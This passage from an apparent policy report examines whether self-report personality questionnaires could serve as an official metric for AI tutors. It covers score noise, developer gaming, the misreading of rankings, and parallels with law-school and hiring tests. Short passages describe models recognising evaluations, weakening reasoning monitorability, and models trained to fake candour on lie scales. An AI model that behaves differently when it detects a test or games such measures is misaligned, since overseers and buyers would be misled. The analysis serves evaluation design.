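**Rotating forms.** The questionnaire's owner can instead draw different items from a large pool for each round. If the pool is public, anyone can check the items, and a developer has to train on hundreds of them to be sure of covering the next round's. Comparisons within a round are still fair in one respect, since every model answers the same items.

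Comparisons between rounds become less precise when the items change. Suppose a model's answers to different agreeableness items have a standard deviation of 0.8, and each form has 20 of them. The average on one form then has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √20 = 0.18, and the difference between two forms has a standard error of 0.18 × √2 = 0.25. An unchanged model's score could move by up to 0.5 points from one year to the next because of the choice of items alone. Repeating some items would reduce this error, but developers could train on them.

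An independent body can run the test so that a developer cannot choose a favourable prompt or hide a bad run. For a questionnaire, this is inexpensive and requires little secrecy.

More demanding arrangements already exist for other kinds of test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI and review its alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Assessors with such access could ask whether a company had trained on a questionnaire, which nobody can tell from a score alone. Other researchers could not repeat their investigation without the same access.

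Having outsiders administer the questionnaire is not enough by itself to prevent gaming. Outsiders ran Chatbot Arena, and developers still reported results selectively. A developer can also practice on a public questionnaire in private, as often as it likes, before the official test.

Test administrators can require a developer to name the exact model before the test, and apply the score only to that model. This would have exposed the use of different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks. Singh and colleagues also recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to a small number of private versions at once, such as three. LMArena did not accept a ban on withdrawing scores, but said that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

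If a company chooses a version of its model for its high questionnaire score, rerunning the questionnaire removes the luck of the original run but not any advantage from the question format. A version chosen because it happened to do well with lettered options would do well with them again. An auditor should therefore retest the released model in formats that played no part in the selection, using an ordinary customer's account.

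Registration makes the metric more open. The burden falls mainly on developers, who would have to disclose how many versions they had tested and keep the registered one available for others to check. Registration cannot detect practice runs that a company does on its own computers.

The Eysenck "lying" scale, on which GPT-4 scored 18, is one way to catch respondents who present themselves too favourably. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes others, including the Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960, which has statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". A chatbot that agrees with this statement might be telling the truth, since it may admit every mistake a user points out, so the thresholds for people do not apply. Because the scales are public, a developer could also train a model to confess to a few small faults to avoid being flagged.

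Comparing answers to public and new items is a better check. Suppose a model averages 4.6 on 20 public agreeableness items and 4.0 on 20 new ones. If the two sets are equally easy to agree with, the gap of 0.6 is larger than the 0.5 that the choice of items would explain in the example above. Testers could find out whether the sets are equally easy to agree with by giving both to models released before the questionnaire became a target. They could also look for Salecha's effect by comparing answers to single items with answers to the full list. Testers can publish everything about both checks except the new items, which work only once.

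Hiding that a model is being tested is harder. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployment, so that models are less likely to recognize an evaluation. A questionnaire cannot be disguised in a similar way, because real users do not ask a chatbot to rate 300 statements about itself. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the institute's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

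A developer that trains its model to describe itself as kind on any item would pass all of these checks. Its registered version would score well in every format, with an outside tester, and on new items. To find out whether the model is actually kind to pupils, an auditor would still have to test it in conversations with them.

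## Whether a published score would mislead regulators and the public

Opponents of a common metric fear that people would trust a published score more than the evidence justifies, partly because it is a number and partly because an official body has endorsed it. An auditor who has run the questionnaire knows that an agreeableness score of 4.5 summarizes how a model described itself, but a parent who sees the score on an education ministry's website may take it as a finding about how the model treats children.

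This could happen even if researchers eventually found some validity in the questionnaire, because a buyer might treat a slightly informative score as settled.

### Why officials and auditors want numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and professionals adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. He rejects the usual explanation for the prestige of numbers, that other fields copied them from the natural sciences because they worked so well there. Porter draws his cases from accounting, insurance, cost-benefit analysis and civil engineering, and finds that numbers matter most where elites are weak and people suspect private deals.

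A school authority buying a tutoring system is in a similar position. If an official explains that the staff preferred tutor A, the company that makes tutor B can complain of favouritism. If the official points to scores of 4.5 and 4.3, the decision no longer looks like anyone's personal choice. The score protects the official in this way whether or not it predicts how the tutors treat pupils, so officials may want it even when the evidence for it is poor.

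In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter writes that private or unwritten knowledge works best in close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal knowledge suits large audiences. Psychologists who work with the Big Five share much unwritten knowledge about which conclusions a score can support, and a journalist who copies the score gets none of it. Porter's account also gives a reason to use numbers, since impersonal rules make it harder for officials to reward their friends.

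From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to fields such as medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE, where he is a professor, auditing had grown from a neutral check on an organization's claims into a way of governing organizations.

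Auditors can rarely judge directly whether a hospital gives good care or a school teaches well, so they usually check whether the organization has procedures and follows them. The organization learns to produce the records auditors look for. This may reassure the public even though the care or teaching has not changed.

A questionnaire is almost ideal for this kind of audit. An auditor could certify that a developer used the right items, presented them in ten formats and reverse-scored the correct ones. A tutor that belittles pupils could still pass, yet a parent would probably read the certificate as approval of the tutor. Power does not think this outcome is inevitable, and argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing can also add value to the work it examines.

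### What rankings did to law schools

The closest precedent for a published ranking of models may be the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of US law schools. To study its effects, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder conducted about 170 interviews with people in legal education. They found schools changing their services, scholarships and even their missions, according to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa.

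ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?* describes two mechanisms in rankings. The first is commensuration, or putting different qualities on one scale. A school that trains public defenders for a poor region and a school that trains corporate lawyers are ranked 60th and 40th, as if they had been trying to do the same thing.

The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Rankings magnify statistically insignificant differences between schools. If one school ranks above another by chance, more strong applicants choose it, its next class has better test scores, and those scores count toward its next rank, so the chance lead becomes a real difference. In admissions data from 1996 to 2003, a school's rank affected where students applied and whom the school admitted, and at some schools these effects could feed into later ranks.

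Espeland (2016) describes a further mechanism, reverse engineering, in which staff work backwards from the ranking to see what would raise it. A school could move scholarship money from applicants who need it to applicants with high test scores. Reverse engineering resembles the gaming of questionnaires, but it also changed how the schools spent their money and whom they taught.

A ranking of tutors would magnify small differences in the same way. Suppose ten tutors score between 4.30 and 4.48 for agreeableness, in steps of 0.02. With ten question formats, the margin of error for the gap between any two tutors is about ±0.26, so the questionnaire cannot reliably distinguish even the first from the last. A published list would still rank them from 1 to 10, and a school authority might consider only the top three.

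The comparison with law school rankings is weaker when it comes to self-fulfilling effects. A law school's rank depended partly on its students' test scores, and a good rank raised those scores directly by attracting stronger applicants. Extra customers would not make an AI tutor describe itself as kinder. They would bring its developer money and experience, which might improve the product, but the effect on the score would be slow and uncertain.

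### Lessons from testing people

Employers have used personality questionnaires in hiring for decades, so there is some evidence of what happens when the scores affect decisions. Employers' interest revived after research in the early 1990s suggested that personality could predict job performance. In *Reconsidering the use of personality tests in personnel selection contexts* (2007), Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, a group that included five former editors of journals in the field, argued that the revival had gone too far.

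They concluded that applicants will always fake their answers to some extent, but that the main problem may be how poorly the tests predict job performance. Kevin Murphy, one of the group, called the tests' validity "disappointingly low", according to Reliable Plant's *Rethinking the use of personality tests in hiring*. They advised employers to reconsider published self-report tests and urged researchers to find alternatives to self-report. If an employer did use a personality test, they thought one customized to the job would be easier to explain to candidates. Their advice resembles the argument for tests built for AI systems.

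Ones and colleagues (2007) disagreed in *In support of personality assessment in organizational settings*. They summarized earlier meta-analyses and concluded that many professionally developed measures are useful predictors of job performance. They thought dismissing all self-report measures would harm both the science and its practice. Morgeson's group replied in *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* that their criticism applied only to selecting staff, not to all personality research. Many critics of using the Big Five in AI governance make the same distinction.

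Part of the disagreement was about statistics. Supervisors' ratings of job performance are noisy, which weakens their correlation with any test. Researchers often correct for this with

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings).

If the observed correlation is 0.15 and the reliability of the ratings is 0.5, the corrected figure is 0.21. Either figure can be reported honestly, but they measure different things, and a test publisher would naturally prefer to print the larger one. The choice also matters for language models. Contreras's raw correlation for verbosity implies a 63% chance of ranking two models correctly, while the corrected correlation implies a 75% chance, so a report that prints only one should label it as raw or corrected.

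Employers kept using personality tests despite the professional debate. Laws that restricted particular uses had clearer effects. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the US from using lie detectors to screen applicants, regardless of how accurate the machine is. It makes exceptions for some security and pharmaceutical firms.

However, the Act covers devices such as polygraphs but not written integrity tests, which ask applicants about past dishonesty and their attitudes to theft. Employers who could no longer use polygraphs could therefore turn to a questionnaire. Similarly, if a regulator banned only Big Five scores from official reports, another self-report scale might replace them.

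Discrimination law also restrains how employers use tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer whose test disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the test is related to the job. This gives employers a reason to validate a test for the way they use it. But the rule does not help applicants if a useless test affects all groups equally.

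Three US associations of psychologists and education researchers jointly publish a professional code, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under the 2014 edition, test publishers should state a test's intended uses, warn against unsupported ones and report measurement error. Courts sometimes consult the code, but it is not a law, and employers who buy tests can ignore it.

Experience with hiring suggests that warnings in a manual, and even criticism by leading experts, do little to limit how a test is used when it is cheap and convenient. Restrictions work better when they apply to a specific decision and someone has the power to enforce them.

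### What developers have to report now

None of the main reporting channels for AI developers is built around personality, and most let developers choose their own tests.

The EU's AI Act covers testing in the most detail. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it does not name any. To help them comply, developers can follow a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes is voluntary.

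In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to consider a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Their examples include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive or manipulate, discriminatory bias, lawlessness, and harmful resistance to having its goals changed, but not agreeableness, warmth or condescension.

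The list of propensities is open-ended, but the code covers them as sources of systemic risk. Every developer that signs must consider four such risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a tutor that flatters pupils would probably not count.

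Under the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the code promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, with examples including question-and-answer sets, simulations and adversarial testing. The draft contained no key performance indicators, and its drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final version. Developers use risk tiers to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. These tiers must be measurable, but developers define them, so a developer could choose both the test and the result needed to pass it.

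In principle, a developer could submit a Big Five inventory as a question-and-answer set. It would have to meet three conditions that Samwald and colleagues set for a rigorous evaluation:

| Condition | What it requires | How a public Big Five inventory would do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results as accurate as possible within the test, supported for example by large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions and keeping test items out of training data | Partly: repeated runs are cheap, but the items are already online |
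| External validity | Results that can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Badly: current evidence does not show that scores predict conduct |
| Reproducibility | Consistent results for other researchers who use the same data, code and conditions | Well, as long as the developer still offers the same version |

A regulator who applied these conditions could reject the inventory as evidence of how a model behaves, without needing a rule against personality tests. The danger is that an inventory does best on reproducibility, which is the easiest condition to check.

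In the US, state laws focus on catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers write the frameworks and set the thresholds themselves, and the law doesn't mention personality measures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028.

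The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, also relies on auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it has four layers. Companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.

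The accord creates no legal duties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as companies policing themselves. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. But there is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

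Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, linked the new controls and audits to the need for public confidence in the technology. Porter and Power describe these conditions, in which the public distrusts an industry and auditors have to produce something that reassures the public. A personality inventory costs about $6 per model and produces tidy numbers, so an auditor might well include one even though nobody requires it.

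### From a test report to a headline

Suppose an auditor tests two tutoring models carefully and writes an accurate report. The table follows one invented score as other people shorten it.

| Document | What it contains | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | "Self-described agreeableness: tutor A 4.5 (95% interval 4.3 to 4.7), tutor B 4.3 (4.1 to 4.5). The difference is within the margin of error. We tested the models without the products' own system prompts. We have no evidence that the score predicts how a tutor treats pupils." | Nothing |
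| Summary table | "Agreeableness: A 4.5, B 4.3" | The intervals, the tie, and the fact that the models described themselves |
| Ministry's press release | "Tutor A is the most agreeable product tested" | The difference between the model and the product that pupils use |
| Headline | "Tutor A is kindest to children, government finds" | The warning that nobody has shown a link with the treatment of pupils |

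A published score could mislead people even if everyone who passes it on is honest. The person making the summary table has one narrow column for each trait, the press officer puts the table into a sentence, and the journalist replaces "agreeable" with a word that readers will understand.

The headline is also far less certain than it sounds. If the score predicts kindness only as well as Contreras's self-descriptions matched human ratings, there is about a 53% chance that A is the kinder tutor.

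Under the EU code, the public would similarly not see some of the caveats. Developers send the EU's AI Office a full report on how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The public may receive only a summary with high-level descriptions, which developers publish only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A parent reading the summary might not notice that a score came from the model's description of itself, though a specialist at the AI Office could.

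The evidence for this kind of misreading comes mainly from other fields, such as law schools and hiring. Researchers could easily test for it directly by showing school officials transcripts from two tutors, giving half of the officials an agreeableness score as well, and measuring how often the score outweighs the transcripts. If the officials largely ignored the score, the worry about authority would be much weaker.

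### The cost of publishing nothing

Supporters can again reply that a flawed public score is better than leaving buyers with developers' own descriptions. A school authority could not use SB 53 or the accord to find out which tutor is more patient.

This reply is persuasive about the need for common evidence, but less so about this particular number. An official score could mislead people who would have been sceptical of the same claim from a company. Parents know to discount a company's claim that its own tutor is kind, but they lose that reason for doubt when a ministry publishes a score of 4.5, even though the score still rests on the tutor's description of itself.

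Instead of a personality score, a public body could report that tutor A belittled simulated pupils in 3 of 200 conversations and tutor B in 19, and put the transcripts online. Those figures would depend on the choice of scenarios and judge, but even a reader who misunderstood them would be thinking about how the tutors treat pupils.

Common scores could also come from someone other than a regulator. Under the EU code, developers promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The code also suggests public leaderboards as one way to monitor models after release. University researchers could use this access to publish questionnaire scores alongside behavioural results. Readers would probably see their work as research, which carries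 less authority than a government rating.

### Rules for reporting a score

If a public body does decide to publish questionnaire scores, it could adopt rules that make them harder to misread.

A published report could begin by stating what each score is for, such as "This score is for studying how a model's self-description changes with its instructions, not for choosing between products." The experience with hiring suggests that buyers would often ignore such a warning, so they need a rule too. An education ministry could forbid schools to use the scores in purchasing decisions, much as the polygraph law forbids a use rather than just advising against it.

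Every score should also include the margin of error that a shared protocol would require. The publisher should group models that the test cannot tell apart and not rank them by number. The ten tutors that scored between 4.30 and 4.48 would then appear in one group, in alphabetical order, and no developer could advertise first place.

The publisher should not combine traits into an overall character score, because the weights would decide the result. Suppose tutor A scores 4.6 for agreeableness and 3.4 for conscientiousness, while tutor B scores 4.0 for both. With equal weights, both score 4.0 overall. If agreeableness counts for 60%, A leads by 4.12 to 4.00, and if it counts for 40%, A trails by 3.88 to 4.00. Choosing between those weights is a judgement about what makes a good tutor, and an overall score would hide it.

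A pass mark causes a different problem, since it can turn a tiny difference in score into a pass or a fail. Suppose the pass mark is 4.0 and a model's true score is 3.95. With ten formats, the standard error is about 0.095, so the model would pass 30% of the time by luck. If its developer could try five times, with new formats each time, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Developers would also know exactly how far they need to raise the score.

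Finally, each score should expire. The EU code already requires developers to update the full report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, they must complete the update before releasing the change. A questionnaire score could similarly expire after six months or when the developer changes the model, whichever comes first. The publisher would then move it from current tables to an archive.

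These rules apply to the body that publishes the score but not to the journalists and salespeople who repeat it, so the most important caveat should be part of the trait's name. If the official label is always "self-described agreeableness", anyone who copies the table also copies the caveat. A headline writer could still delete "self-described", but a caveat in a footnote would be lost without anyone deleting it.
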